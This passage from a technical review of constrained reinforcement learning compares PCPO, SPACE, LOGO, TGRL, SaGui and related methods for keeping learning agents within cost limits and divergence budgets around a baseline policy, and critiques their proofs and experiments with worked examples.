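In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) saw something similar when they applied the rule to a cost limit. The cost fluctuated because the weight did not adapt quickly enough, and it fluctuated most on one of the simplest tasks. Raising β made the agent too cautious about reward. A fixed weight gave slightly more reward and nearly met the limit, but finding a good value took a lot of effort.

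There may be no good fixed weight for enforcing a cost limit. In the car example from the first section, the best policy is to toss a coin between driving fast and driving slowly. Always driving fast is best when the weight on braking is low, and always driving slowly is best when it is high. At one weight in between, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the penalty doesn't single out the mixture that meets the limit. A KL penalty avoids this problem because the best policy changes gradually with the weight.

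### Projection

A projection-based algorithm first updates the policy for reward alone, then replaces the result with the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint, so it doesn't need a penalty weight for the constraint. A 2020 paper introduced this method for cost limits as projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO). Its four authors later wrote the SPACE paper.

PCPO differs most clearly from CPO, the earlier trust-region method, when the current policy is well over the cost limit. CPO looks for the best update that lies within both the trust region and the cost limit. If the two don't overlap, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. PCPO can always take its reward step and then project, because the projection is allowed to leave the trust region.

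Yang and colleagues prove in the PCPO paper that a policy already within the cost limit stays in the trust region after projection, provided that the set of feasible policies is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. For a policy that exceeds the limit by b, the trust-region size δ in their worst-case bounds becomes δ + αb², where α is larger when the cost responds only weakly to the policy, so the bounds weaken as b grows. *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on safe reinforcement learning, describes PCPO's trade-off as a simpler update in exchange for enforcing feasibility only after the reward step.

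Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over their tasks. At equal reward, PCPO had 66 times fewer violations than CPO on one simple task and 15 times fewer on another.

Projection also works with other measures of distance. *SPoRt* (2025) projects a new policy onto the set of policies whose probability ratio to a base policy stays within a bound α, much like the caps in the previous section. In a training run with α = 100, the reward rose as the policy moved away from the base policy, then levelled off near the edge of the permitted set.

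### How SPACE updates a policy

SPACE inserts a projection towards the baseline between PCPO's two steps. Each update has the following parts:

1. A trust-region step, as in TRPO, raises the reward without regard to the baseline or the cost.
2. A projection moves the result to the nearest policy within the divergence budget h_D.
3. A second projection moves that policy to the nearest one within the cost limit h_C.

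SPACE can enlarge the budget between updates, depending on how reward and cost have changed.

Solving these problems exactly for a neural network would take too long, so Yang and colleagues approximate reward, divergence from the baseline and cost as linear functions of x, the change in the network's parameters. Let g, a and c be the gradients of reward, divergence and cost. The current policy exceeds its divergence limit by b = J_D − h_D and its cost limit by d = J_C − h_C, where a negative value means the policy is within that limit. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the policy's behaviour, so ½xᵀFx approximates the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

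The reward step then maximises gᵀx subject to ½xᵀFx ≤ δ. Its solution is

x₁ = u F⁻¹g, with u = √( 2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ).

The first projection finds the x₂ that minimises ½(x₂ − x₁)ᵀL(x₂ − x₁) subject to aᵀx₂ + b ≤ 0. The second finds the x₃ nearest to x₂, by the same measure, subject to cᵀx₃ + d ≤ 0. Setting L = F minimises the change in behaviour (the KL projection), while setting L to the identity matrix I minimises the change in the parameters (the 2-norm projection).

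Yang and colleagues combine everything in a single formula:

x = x₁ − [ (aᵀx₁ + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a) ]⁺ L⁻¹a − [ (cᵀx₁ + d) / (cᵀL⁻¹c) ]⁺ L⁻¹c.

Each numerator is the amount by which the policy would exceed a limit after the reward step. The symbol [ ]⁺ replaces a negative number with zero, so a limit that the policy still meets after that step needs no correction.

The projection's first correction is less sensitive to an overconfident baseline than a penalty would be. For example, in a one-step task with a budget of 5 nats and no reward step, the learner's mean action might be 0.3 away from the baseline's. If the baseline's variance is 0.001, the divergence is 45 nats and its gradient is 300. The projection divides the excess of 40 nats by the gradient and moves the action by 0.13. If the variance is a tenth of that, the gradient rises to 3,000, but the projection moves the action by only 0.15.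 Repeated corrections still move the learner towards a bad action if the baseline's action is bad.

### Adding the two corrections

The combined formula does not quite solve the problem in the list above. Yang and colleagues explain in their supplement that, to save computation, they project x₁ rather than x₂ onto the cost limit, then add the two corrections. The sum matches the result of projecting in sequence if the policy needs no divergence correction, or if that correction does not change the cost. Otherwise the two results can differ a lot.

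A two-parameter example, which is not from the paper, shows how. Let F = L = I and let the reward step be x₁ = (1, 0). The policy starts at its divergence budget, so b = 0, and exceeds its cost limit by d = 0.8. The gradients are a = (1, 0) for divergence and c = (−0.6, 0.8) for cost.

After the reward step, the divergence excess is 1 and the cost excess is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. Both gradients have length 1, so the corrections are 1 × (1, 0) and 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting both from x₁ gives (0.12, −0.16), where the cost excess is −0.072 − 0.128 + 0.8 = 0.6.

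| Update | Change in parameters | Cost excess | Divergence excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step only | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both corrections added | (0.12, −0.16) | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Projections in sequence | (0.48, −0.64) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Nearest point within both limits | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The summed formula leaves a higher cost than the reward step alone, because the divergence correction undoes a step that was reducing the cost. Projecting in sequence meets the cost limit but breaks the divergence limit. Alternating the two projections repeatedly would approach the point that meets both limits, and each round would reduce the excess cost to 36% of its previous value. The PCPO paper recommends alternating projections for problems with several constraints, whereas SPACE makes a single pass.

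In the example, moving towards the baseline raises the cost, which happens when the baseline is less safe than the learner. This is one of the cases SPACE is meant to handle. The error need not be serious in practice, since later updates can correct it, and SPACE's policies ended up within their cost limits in the experiments. However, the paper states that the last step ensures constraint satisfaction at every iteration, and the formula doesn't guarantee this even if the straight-line approximations are exact.

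### The convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that SPACE converges on a simplified problem. Let f be the negative of the reward, as a function of the parameters θ, and let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of parameters that satisfy the cost limit and the divergence budget, respectively. The theorem assumes that both sets are fixed and convex, that they overlap, and that their diameters are at most H. It also assumes that the gradient of f is bounded and changes gradually.

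Under these assumptions, there are step sizes with which SPACE needs at most on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach a point θ* in both sets that satisfies

∇f(θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*) ≥ −ε for every θ in both sets.

At such a point, to a first approximation, no other permitted policy earns more than ε extra reward. Halving ε quadruples the maximum number of iterations. This condition applies to the KL projection. The 2-norm projection has a slightly different condition and generally converges to a different policy.

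Little of this applies to the algorithm used in the experiments. The set of neural-network parameters that meet a cost limit is not generally convex, and C₂ changes whenever SPACE changes its budget. The proof applies the projections in sequence, whereas the experiments used the summed formula. The proof also defines each step size in terms of the points that the step leads to, so the size can't be calculated in advance, and the experiments instead used a trust region of constant size. Yang and colleagues call the assumption about diameters too strong. The theorem doesn't bound the number of cost violations during learning.

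The guaranteed progress per iteration is greater when H is smaller, and they take this as support for starting with a small divergence budget. But H has to cover both the region around the baseline and the set of policies within the cost limit. If that set is large, shrinking the region does not reduce H, and they acknowledge in the supplement that the size of the set then determines the speed.

### The main comparison

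Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on the car race and four other kinds of task. Two of these have versions for both a moving point and a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant".

| Task | Reward for | Cost for | Cost limit | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Green apples | Red apples | 0.5 (point), 0.2 (ant) | 1,200 (point), 1,500 (ant) |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Leaving a strip narrower than the circle | 5 | 1,000 (point), 2,500 (ant) |
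| Grid | Fast traffic in a grid of streets | Traffic lights staying red for over 7 seconds | 0 | 200 |
| Bottleneck | Vehicles getting through a merge | Human drivers stuck at low speed for over 10 seconds | 0 | 300 |
| Car race | New tiles of track | Uses of the brake | 5 | 600 |

The experiments compared SPACE with five other methods, running each method five times with different random seeds. One was PCPO, which does not use the baseline policy. The other four added a divergence penalty to the objective of CPO or PCPO, with a weight that was either fixed or meant to decrease during training.

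Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that SPACE averaged 40% higher reward and 10 times fewer constraint violations. They plot learning curves but give no table of final scores, so it is hard to tell which tasks contribute most to these averages. On the three tasks in the main text (grid, bottleneck and car race), SPACE was the only method to meet the cost limit every time, and it did so at least twice as fast as the others. It got at least 10% more reward than the best competitor in the bottleneck and the car race. It got less on the grid, which they attribute to the competitors never finding a policy within the cost limit.

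They chose these tasks as the more challenging ones. In the supplement, the methods with a fading weight had reward and cost comparable to or slightly better than SPACE's on the point and ant tasks, which make up four of the seven combinations of task and agent. The case for SPACE over a fading penalty therefore depends on the two traffic tasks and the car race. Even in the car race, the PCPO version with a fading weight did better than the CPO version, according to the supplement.

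There are also doubts about how well the penalty methods were set up. The paper gives the fading schedule as

λ ← λ^β, with 0 < β < 1,

and states that the weight was 1 in all experiments. But 1 raised to any power is 1, so this weight never fades. Other starting values don't help, because a weight of 0.5 would rise towards 1 and a weight of 2 would fall towards 1, and neither would approach zero. As printed, the fading methods are identical to the fixed ones. Their results differ, though, so the experiments probably used another schedule. The printed objective also adds the divergence term instead of subtracting it, which would reward the learner for moving away from the baseline. This is probably a misprint too, as the divergence fell throughout training when the weight was fixed.

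Using a weight of 1 for every task is questionable because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards, as the braking example showed. The rewards in these tasks range from 10 points for an apple to fractions of a point for traffic speed. The same researchers had written a year earlier that a fixed weight takes a lot of effort to choose. A well-tuned penalty might have performed closer to SPACE.

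None of the competing methods used a learned multiplier on the divergence, so the experiments leave out at least one way of enforcing a limit. PCPO had no baseline policy, so the comparison with it mostly measures the benefit of having one.

Some of these gaps may be due to long computation times. SPACE was about as fast per update as the other methods, but an update in the car race took 972 seconds, so a run of 600 updates would take almost a week.

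The choice of projection also mattered. In the point gather task, the KL projection gave 25% more reward than the 2-norm projection while still meeting the cost limit. In the traffic tasks, the 2-norm projection kept to the cost limit better. Yang and colleagues report the better projection for each task, but a designer would have to try both to know which one that is.

### Independent tests of projection

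Other groups have since tested PCPO, but apparently not SPACE. OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, and its *Case Study* compares PCPO with CPO and two other methods on four tasks, with five seeds and 10 million training steps. PCPO had lower constraint costs than CPO but also lower rewards. This supports the original claim about violations but contradicts the claim of higher reward, at least on these tasks.

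*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same library to compare PCPO with its own new method and two others, one of them based on a learned multiplier. On a task with a simulated ant, PCPO and the new method stayed within the cost limit, but the learned multiplier did not. The new method also earned more reward than PCPO on this task, and it did better than PCPO on both safety and reward in a task with a hopping robot. Papers tend to present the methods they introduce favorably, so the result for the multiplier is more informative than the new method's ranking.

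Both comparisons suggest that projecting onto a cost limit produces cautious policies. SPACE ends each update with a similar correction, so its policies may be cautious too, and its lower reward on the traffic grid is weak evidence of this. Neither comparison included a baseline policy, so they provide no evidence about the projection towards the baseline, the step that distinguishes SPACE from PCPO.

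## Rules for changing the divergence budget during training

Early in training, a learner has little experience and benefits from staying near the baseline policy, but later it may have to move away from the baseline to improve. A fixed divergence budget has to suit both stages, so researchers have devised rules that change the budget, or the weight of a divergence penalty, during training. These rules respond to elapsed time, progress in reward, or cost. The choice of rule affects safety because, when the cost rises, one rule may let the learner move further from the baseline while another makes it move closer.

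### The budget rule in SPACE

SPACE responds to both cost and reward. At each update it compares the current policy with the previous one. If the cost has risen or the reward has fallen, it sets

h_D ← h_D + v( J_C(π) − h_C )²,

and otherwise it leaves the budget alone. Yang and colleagues used v = 10 in all their tasks.

Each trigger has a separate reason. A rising cost may mean that the region around the baseline contains no feasible policy, so the region has to grow until it contains one. Falling reward may mean that the baseline is limiting the learner's progress.

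The car race, with its cost limit of 5 and initial budget of 5 nats, shows how the rule behaves:

| Cost of current policy | Trigger | Increase (nats) | New budget (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Cost rose | 10 | 15 |
| 5.5 | Reward fell | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | Reward fell | 0 | 17.5 |
| 1 | Reward fell | 160 | 177.5 |

The budget never shrinks. After the first increase, it exceeds 13.8 nats, the point at which a limit gives no protection against a one-in-a-million disaster. At the last row's budget, the learner could cut its probability of braking from 50% to 21% at every step of the race.

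Because the rule squares the difference, it treats a policy whose cost is 4 below the limit the same as one whose cost is 4 above it. Very safe policies can therefore get the largest increases when their reward dips. A policy exactly at the limit gets no increase, even if the baseline is causing its reward to fall.

In the two traffic tasks, the cost limit is zero and costs can't be negative, so every feasible policy has a cost of exactly zero. The budget increase for a feasible policy is therefore always zero, and the reward trigger can no longer enlarge the budget once SPACE has found one.

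How much the budget increases also depends on the units of cost. When a policy with zero cost loses reward, the budget grows by 250 nats in the circle tasks, where the cost limit is 5, but by 0.4 nats in the ant gather task, where the cost limit is 0.2. Yang and colleagues report that the choice of v hardly affects performance, because later updates can always raise the budget again, but they give no figures for other values.

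Random measurement error also raises the budget, even when the policy isn't getting worse. Suppose the policy in the car race has stopped changing and its average cost is exactly 5, but each measurement of that cost is off by about 0.5, which is realistic because each update uses only about ten races. If the errors in cost and reward are independent, at least one of the two will seem to get worse in three updates out of four, and each of those updates will raise the budget by an average of 2.5 nats. Over 600 updates that adds about 1,100 nats, or more than one nat per step. The learner could then always choose, at every step, an action that the baseline takes only a third of the time.

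### Does the rule guarantee a feasible policy?

Yang and colleagues justify the rule with a lemma stating that if the budget grows by at least a term of order (J_C(π) − h_C)², the region around the baseline will contain a feasible policy and reach the edge of the feasible set. The best policy often lies on that edge because it uses the whole cost allowance.

Their proof takes a policy π* on that edge, with a cost of exactly h_C, and works out its divergence from the baseline. In each state,

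KL(π* ‖ π_B) = KL(π ‖ π_B) + KL(π* ‖ π) + Σ ( π*(a) − π(a) ) ln( π(a) / π_B(a) ).

On the right-hand side, KL(π ‖ π_B) is the current policy's divergence from the baseline, so the other two terms give the extra divergence the learner needs to reach π*. Yang and colleagues bound KL(π* ‖ π) from below by a multiple of (J_C(π) − h_C)², since two policies with different costs must behave differently. From this they conclude that an increase of that order is enough.

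A lower bound can't support this conclusion because it gives only the least divergence that could be needed, and the lemma requires an amount that is sure to be enough.

The lower bound is also flawed. Yang and colleagues derive it from the CPO bound by dropping the term for the average cost advantage of π*. That term is normally negative when π* has a lower cost than the current policy, which is the case that matters here, and dropping it then makes the bound too strong. For example, in a single-state task where the current policy brakes half the time and π* brakes 49.9% of the time, with γ = 0.99 and ε defined as in CPO, the printed inequality requires a divergence of at least 0.00005 nats, but the true divergence is 0.000002 nats.

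This flaw is easy to repair. Replacing ε with the largest cost advantage of any single action gives a valid inequality for the average divergence over the current policy's states:

average KL(π* ‖ π) ≥ (1 − γ)⁴ ( J_C(π) − h_C )² / ( 2 max|A_C|² ).

But the bound is only five billionths of a nat for a cost excess of 1, γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1. The experiments did not discount cost, and with γ = 1 the bound is zero. The lemma therefore accounts for the square but not for the value v = 10.

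The sum at the end of the identity is a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues include it in the term of order (J_C(π) − h_C)², but for small changes the sum shrinks in proportion to the cost excess, not to its square. Close to the cost limit, the rule can therefore add too little to the divergence budget.

Suppose the baseline brakes at a random 2% of the 1,000 steps in a race, or 20 times, and the limit is 5. The closest policy that meets this limit has a divergence of 8.2 nats, so no feasible policy fits within a budget of 5 nats. The best the learner can do within that budget is about 7.7 uses of the brake. If the rule is triggered at that point, it adds more than 70 nats to the budget, when 3.2 would have been enough. If the budget were 8.1 nats, the learner could get down to 5.06 uses, and the rule would add only 0.035 of the 0.083 nats still needed.

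Yang and colleagues reply that the budget will become large enough during training. In practice they are right. In exact arithmetic, the increases in the example shrink so fast that the budget never quite reaches 8.2 nats, but after a hundred increases the cost is within about 0.001 of the limit, and measurement error would soon close the remaining gap. However, almost any rule that keeps raising the budget would succeed in the same way, so the argument doesn't favour this one.

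The proof also changes the meaning of h_D, from the budget in the lemma to the current policy's actual divergence. The two can differ because SPACE's approximate projections may leave the policy outside its budget. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the lemma doesn't show that the region will ever contain the best feasible policy.

### How much the adjustable budget helped

Yang and colleagues compared SPACE with a version whose budget stayed at its initial value. In the ant circle task, the version with the adjustable budget earned 2.3 times as much reward. The divergence curves show that the better policies had moved well away from the baseline, which was a poor guide to that task. In the point gather task, both versions earned the same reward. Divergence fell throughout training in that task, so the budget was probably not restricting the learner.

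In the ant circle task and the car race, average reward, cost and divergence from the baseline were similar whether the budget started at 1, 5 or 25 nats. This is as expected if the rule's changes to the budget soon outweigh its initial value. A policy that is 2 over the cost limit triggers an increase of 40 nats, more than the range of starting values.

The small initial budget made the results less reliable. In the car race, the standard deviation of the reward across runs was six times larger with an initial budget of 1 nat than with 25. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a sixfold difference is still large. Yang and colleagues suggest that the projection is the cause. When the policy is far outside a small region, the straight-line approximation of the divergence is poor, and the policy zigzags instead of moving directly towards the baseline.

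These experiments show that letting the budget grow can help a lot when the baseline is poor. But we can't tell from them whether it should grow in response to cost and reward, because Yang and colleagues did not test either trigger alone or compare their rule with a budget that grows on a fixed schedule.

### Fading with time

Fixed schedules are the simplest rules, and they usually act on the weight of an imitation term instead of a budget. A well-known example is the demo-augmented policy gradient, or DAPG, which Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a simulated robot hand to open doors and use tools, with 25 human demonstrations for each task. The agent first copies the demonstrations, then learns from reward while a second term keeps pulling it towards the demonstrated actions. At update k, the weight of this term is

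w_k = λ₀ λ₁ᵏ max A_R,

with λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95. The factor λ₁ᵏ falls to 0.006 after 100 updates. The maximum advantage A_R keeps the demonstrations in proportion to the reward signal, so that multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the balance between the two. With demonstrations, the hand learned its tasks from the equivalent of a few hours of robot experience, much less than it needed without them.

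Yang and colleagues tested SPACE against penalties that fade during training. They state that these penalties follow DAPG's schedule, so they probably multiplied the penalty weight by a constant instead of using the formula they printed.

Kickstarting, which Simon Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018, trains a new student agent with the help of an existing teacher. The student minimises

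L_RL + λ_k H(π_T ‖ π_S),

where L_RL is its ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and H is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. For a fixed teacher, minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL(teacher ‖ student), the mode-covering order. To avoid choosing the schedule for λ_k by hand, the researchers trained a population of students with different weights, repeatedly copied the most successful ones, and varied their weights slightly. On a set of 30 game-like tasks, a student with several specialist teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in almost a tenth of the steps, and its final score was 42% higher.

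A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the learner's progress. The weight may fade while the learner still needs the baseline, or fade so late that the baseline limits the learner's improvement. Searching over a population of schedules addresses this problem, but it requires many training runs, which is rarely practical outside a simulator.

### Loosening as reward improves

LOGO (Learning Online with Guidance Offline) reduces the baseline's influence on the learner only when reward improves. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, designed it for tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent receives almost no signal until it has completed part of the task. An untrained agent may never get that far, so it depends on a baseline to guide it to the rewards.

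Like SPACE, LOGO begins each update with a trust-region step for reward. It then moves the resulting policy π′ towards the baseline by solving

minimise KL(π ‖ π_B) subject to max KL(π ‖ π′) ≤ δ_k,

where the maximum is over states. SPACE does the opposite, since it moves the policy as little as possible while bringing it within a set distance of the baseline. A large number therefore has opposite meanings in the two algorithms. A large h_D gives SPACE's learner more freedom, but a large δ_k lets LOGO drag its learner further back towards the baseline. As δ_k approaches zero, LOGO turns into ordinary TRPO.

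LOGO keeps δ_k constant for an initial period. After that, whenever the average return of the current iteration exceeds the average over the past ten, it sets

δ_k ← αδ_k,

with α = 0.95 in most tasks. For a simulated running robot, δ_k started at 0.2, while the trust region for the reward step was 0.01. The length of a step grows with the square root of its limit, so the step towards the baseline was at first about 4.5 times as long as the step for reward. It takes 59 reductions to make them equal.

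Comparing the current return with a ten-iteration average makes the rule less sensitive to noise than SPACE's, but not immune to it. If the learner has stopped improving and its returns only fluctuate, the current return will exceed the recent average about half the time. With α = 0.95, δ_k then halves about every 27 iterations, so the learner can lose its guidance without making any progress.

Rengarajan and colleagues tested LOGO on four tasks with simulated bodies and sparse rewards, using demonstrations from a partly trained agent. The demonstrations were short, totaling just 183 steps in one task. LOGO performed nearly as well as TRPO trained on detailed rewards, while TRPO with sparse rewards made little progress. Pure imitation did no better than the demonstrator. LOGO also outperformed DAPG in three of the four tasks.

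The most direct evidence for the rule comes from varying its settings on one of these tasks, a hopping robot. With α = 1, the pull towards the baseline never weakened, and the agent ended up performing about as well as the demonstrator. When the researchers delayed the first reduction in this pull until iteration 500 or 1,000, performance rose as soon as the reductions began. Both results suggest that the baseline was limiting the agent's performance. Starting the reductions at iteration 1, 50 or 100 gave similar results, so the particular trigger mattered less.

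LOGO was then used to train a wheeled robot to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The baseline was trained in a simple simulator with no obstacle, so it had learned to reach targets but nearly always crashed when there was an obstacle. LOGO's agent could also detect the obstacle with a laser scanner. It learned to drive around it in a more realistic simulator, and did so on the real robot too. The baseline was therefore useful even though it was unsafe. However, a collision only reduced the agent's reward by one point, and no separate constraint limited the number of crashes during training.

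Rengarajan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much each update changes the reward. They assume that in the early stages, switching to the baseline's actions would help in every state, by an average advantage of at least β. With a trust region of size δ, the change in reward is then at least

β/(1 − γ) − √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² − ( ε′/(1 − γ) ) √( 2 KL(π_new ‖ π_B) ),

where ε and ε′ are the largest reward advantages before and after the trust-region step, and the divergence is an average over the states that the new policy visits. The first term is the gain from guidance, and TRPO's bound has nothing like it. But at the settings used in the experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term outweighs it unless β is more than 14 times ε. An average advantage can't exceed the largest advantage, so the bound is in effect always negative. It shows that a good baseline can help, but not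 that any update will improve the policy.

A second bound covers the later stages, when the baseline is no longer better than the learner. It limits the harm from guidance to 3R_max δ_k/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest single-step reward. The proof treats the KL limit δ_k as a limit on total variation distance, but by Pinsker's inequality, the correct factor is √(δ_k/2) instead of δ_k, which makes the bound seven times larger when δ_k = 0.01. Rengarajan and colleagues conclude that LOGO's guarantee is similar to TRPO's once δ_k is of the order of √δ, or 0.1 in their experiments. With the correct factor, δ_k has to fall to the order of δ, or 0.01.

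### Comparison with a learner that has no teacher

A rise in reward doesn't show whether the baseline is helping, since the learner might have improved just as much without it. Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning, or TGRL, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by training a companion policy π_R on reward alone. The main policy then solves

maximise J_R(π) − αI(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_R),

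where I(π) measures how far the policy departs from the teacher. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the effective weight on imitation becomes α/(1 + λ). If the main policy earns less than its companion, λ rises and the teacher loses influence. If it earns more, λ falls and the teacher regains influence. Unlike the rules in SPACE and LOGO, this one can tighten as well as loosen.

Shenfeld and colleagues reported that TGRL outperformed earlier methods without separate tuning for each task. In some of their test tasks, the teacher had information that the student lacked, so copying the teacher could be a mistake.

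TGRL requires a second learner that explores without any help from the baseline. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real vehicle the second learner would make the dangerous mistakes that the baseline was supposed to prevent. TGRL also compares only rewards, so a baseline that keeps the learner safe but slows it down would steadily lose influence.

### Tightening when the learner is unsafe

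A safe baseline is most valuable when the learner is unsafe, and SaGui, short for Safe Guide, uses it in that way. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, a different team from the one behind SPACE, train two policies. The guide learns in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents don't matter. It receives cost signals but no task reward, only a bonus for moving around, so it learns to explore widely and safely. The student then learns the real task with the reward

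R + ω ln( π_guide(a|s) / π_student(a|s) ),

plus a bonus for randomness. On average, the logarithm is −KL(student ‖ guide), so ω is the weight of a divergence penalty.

The training algorithm already has a Lagrange multiplier β for the cost limit, which rises while the student is unsafe. SaGui simply sets

ω = β.

An unsafe student therefore feels a strong pull towards the guide, and a student that stays safe gradually becomes free of it.

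Using one number for both β and ω leaves one fewer setting to choose, but β is a penalty per unit of cost and ω is a penalty per nat of divergence. If a designer recorded each collision as a cost of 10 instead of 1, and raised the cost limit to match, the right value of β would fall to a tenth. The penalty for diverging from the guide would then fall to a tenth too, even though the task is the same.

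SaGui also controls which policy acts. In the version that worked best, the student starts each episode, and if it incurs any cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student learns from the data both policies collect, weighted to correct for actions it would not have chosen itself.

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested this on three navigation tasks in which a simulated robot must reach a goal without touching hazards, with ten runs for each method. SaGui kept its average cost within the limit throughout training. The only other method to do so, EGPO, had the advantage of an expert already trained on the target task. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on. Pre-training an agent on the guide's task and then fine-tuning it did not prevent this and sometimes made it worse.

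An ablation suggests that safety during training came from the guide taking control, and that the adaptive weight made learning faster. When the researchers replaced ω = β with a constant or with a weight that faded linearly, the agent was just as safe but took longer to reach a high reward. When they kept the adaptive weight but let the student act alone, the agent broke the limit early in training.

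The guide's safety guarantee depends on the simulator. The researchers prove that a policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task if the two share the same actions, costs work the same way in both, and the simulator's cost limit is at least as strict. The results also exclude the training the guide needs, which the researchers justify by noting that one guide can serve many tasks.

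### Opposite responses to a rising cost

SPACE reduces the baseline's influence on the learner when the learner's cost rises, while SaGui increases it as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. Both responses can be right because the methods make different assumptions about the baseline. SaGui uses a safe guide policy as its baseline, so moving towards it lowers the cost. SPACE allows for baselines that may be causing the excess cost, so it lets the learner move further away from them.

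Each rule can do harm with the wrong kind of baseline. If SPACE is given a safe baseline and the learner drifts into unsafe behavior, the rising cost enlarges the budget and lets the learner drift further. The only remaining protection is then SPACE's projection onto the cost limit.

SaGui's rule would fail in a different way with an unsafe baseline. For a single decision, and leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the best policy under a price β for both cost and divergence multiplies the baseline's probability of each action by

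e^(R/β − C),

where C is the cost of the action, and rescales the results. As β rises, the reward term disappears and only e^(−C) is left. The odds of an action with a cost of 1 can then fall by a factor of only 2.7, no matter how large β becomes. A learner whose baseline brakes 20 times in 1,000 steps would get down to about 7.5 uses of the brake, which is still over the limit of 5. The multiplier would keep growing, and the learner would end up ignoring its reward and breaking the cost limit anyway. SPACE avoids this trap because its cost correction doesn't get weaker relative to the baseline's pull as the budget grows.

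A designer who can run the baseline a few times can measure its average cost before choosing between the two. The choice is harder when the baseline is safe in some states and unsafe in others, because a single budget or weight has to apply to both.

### Moving the baseline itself

The rules so far change how strongly the baseline holds the learner but leave the baseline where it is. PROTO, a method that Jianxiong Li and colleagues published in 2023, moves the baseline as well. It belongs to offline-to-online learning, in which an agent first trains on recorded data and then continues in the live environment. The fixed reference policy from the recordings protects the agent from a sudden collapse when it goes live, but later becomes an obstacle. PROTO replaces it at each iteration by solving

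maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( R_t − α ln( π(a_t|s_t) / π_k(a_t|s_t) ) ) ],

where π_k is the agent's own policy from the previous iteration and π₀ is the policy trained on the recordings. In practice, the reference is a slowly moving average of recent policies, and α fades over time. The researchers reported more stable early training and better final performance than earlier offline-to-online methods on standard simulated robot tasks.

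For a single decision, moving the reference has the same effect as a fading weight. Each iteration multiplies the probability of an action by e^(R/α), so after n iterations the policy is the original baseline times e^(nR/α). A penalty towards the original baseline with weight α/n would give the same policy. The baseline's influence therefore fades with each iteration, whether or not the agent is safe. In the earlier example of braking or coasting at a bend, with α = 1, the probability of coasting rises from 0.73 after one iteration to 0.993 after five.

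Yang and colleagues suggest a slower version of the same idea for SPACE. Their budget rule may never make the region large enough to contain the best policy, so they propose running SPACE several times, using each run's final policy as the next run's baseline. As evidence, they cite the bottleneck task, where the baseline was a policy trained with PCPO. SPACE earned more reward than PCPO and met the cost limit sooner. But SPACE benefited from PCPO's training as well as its own, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

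Moving the baseline also weakens any protection a divergence limit gives, because each new limit applies only to the latest baseline. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the original baseline, a learner with a single budget of 2 nats can raise the risk to at most 18%. If the learner instead has two stages of 1 nat each, and its policy at the end of the first stage becomes the new baseline, the risk can reach 9.5% in the first stage and 68% in the second.

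## When the baseline policy breaks the cost limit

If the baseline is unsafe, every policy within the divergence budget may exceed the cost limit, and then the learner can't stay within both limits. The severity of the conflict depends on the divergence between the baseline and the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. This divergence can be calculated in simple cases.

### How the two limits fit together

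The policies within the divergence budget form a region around the baseline. When the baseline exceeds the cost limit and the budget is small, no policy in this region meets the limit. Increasing the budget expands the region until it includes policies that do, and the learner can then search among them for high reward.

When the baseline is very cautious and the divergence limit is small, every policy within the divergence limit also meets the cost limit. The learner can then obey both limits, but it can't use its full cost allowance, which usually lowers its reward. The two limits never conflict when the baseline meets the cost limit, because the learner can always copy the baseline.

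### The smallest workable budget

Take a problem with one state and two actions. The risky action costs 1, the safe action costs nothing, and the cost limit is 0.1, so the learner may take the risk at most 10% of the time. If the baseline takes it with a probability p above 0.1, the nearest feasible policy takes it exactly 10% of the time. The smallest workable budget is that policy's divergence from the baseline:

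h_min = 0.1 ln( 0.1/p ) + 0.9 ln( 0.9/(1 − p) ).

For p = 0.5 this is 0.368 nats, as in the first section's braking example. The last column of the table gives the same policy's divergence with the baseline as the first argument.

| Baseline's probability of the risky action | Smallest budget, learner first (nats) | Baseline first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
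| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.999 | 5.89 | 2.29 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.30 |

For a bad baseline, each tenfold fall in its probability of acting safely adds about 2.07 nats to the divergence budget the learner needs. Most of the divergence comes from the safe action, which the learner has to take far more often than the baseline does. If the baseline never takes it, no finite budget is enough. If the baseline is instead the first argument of the divergence, the divergence never exceeds 2.30 nats.

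These figures are for a single decision. If the agent faces the same choice at 100 steps and its total cost is limited to 10, the smallest budget is 100 times larger. That is 37 nats for a baseline that takes the risk half the time and 382 nats for one that takes it 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues started SPACE with budgets of 3 to 10 nats, depending on the task.

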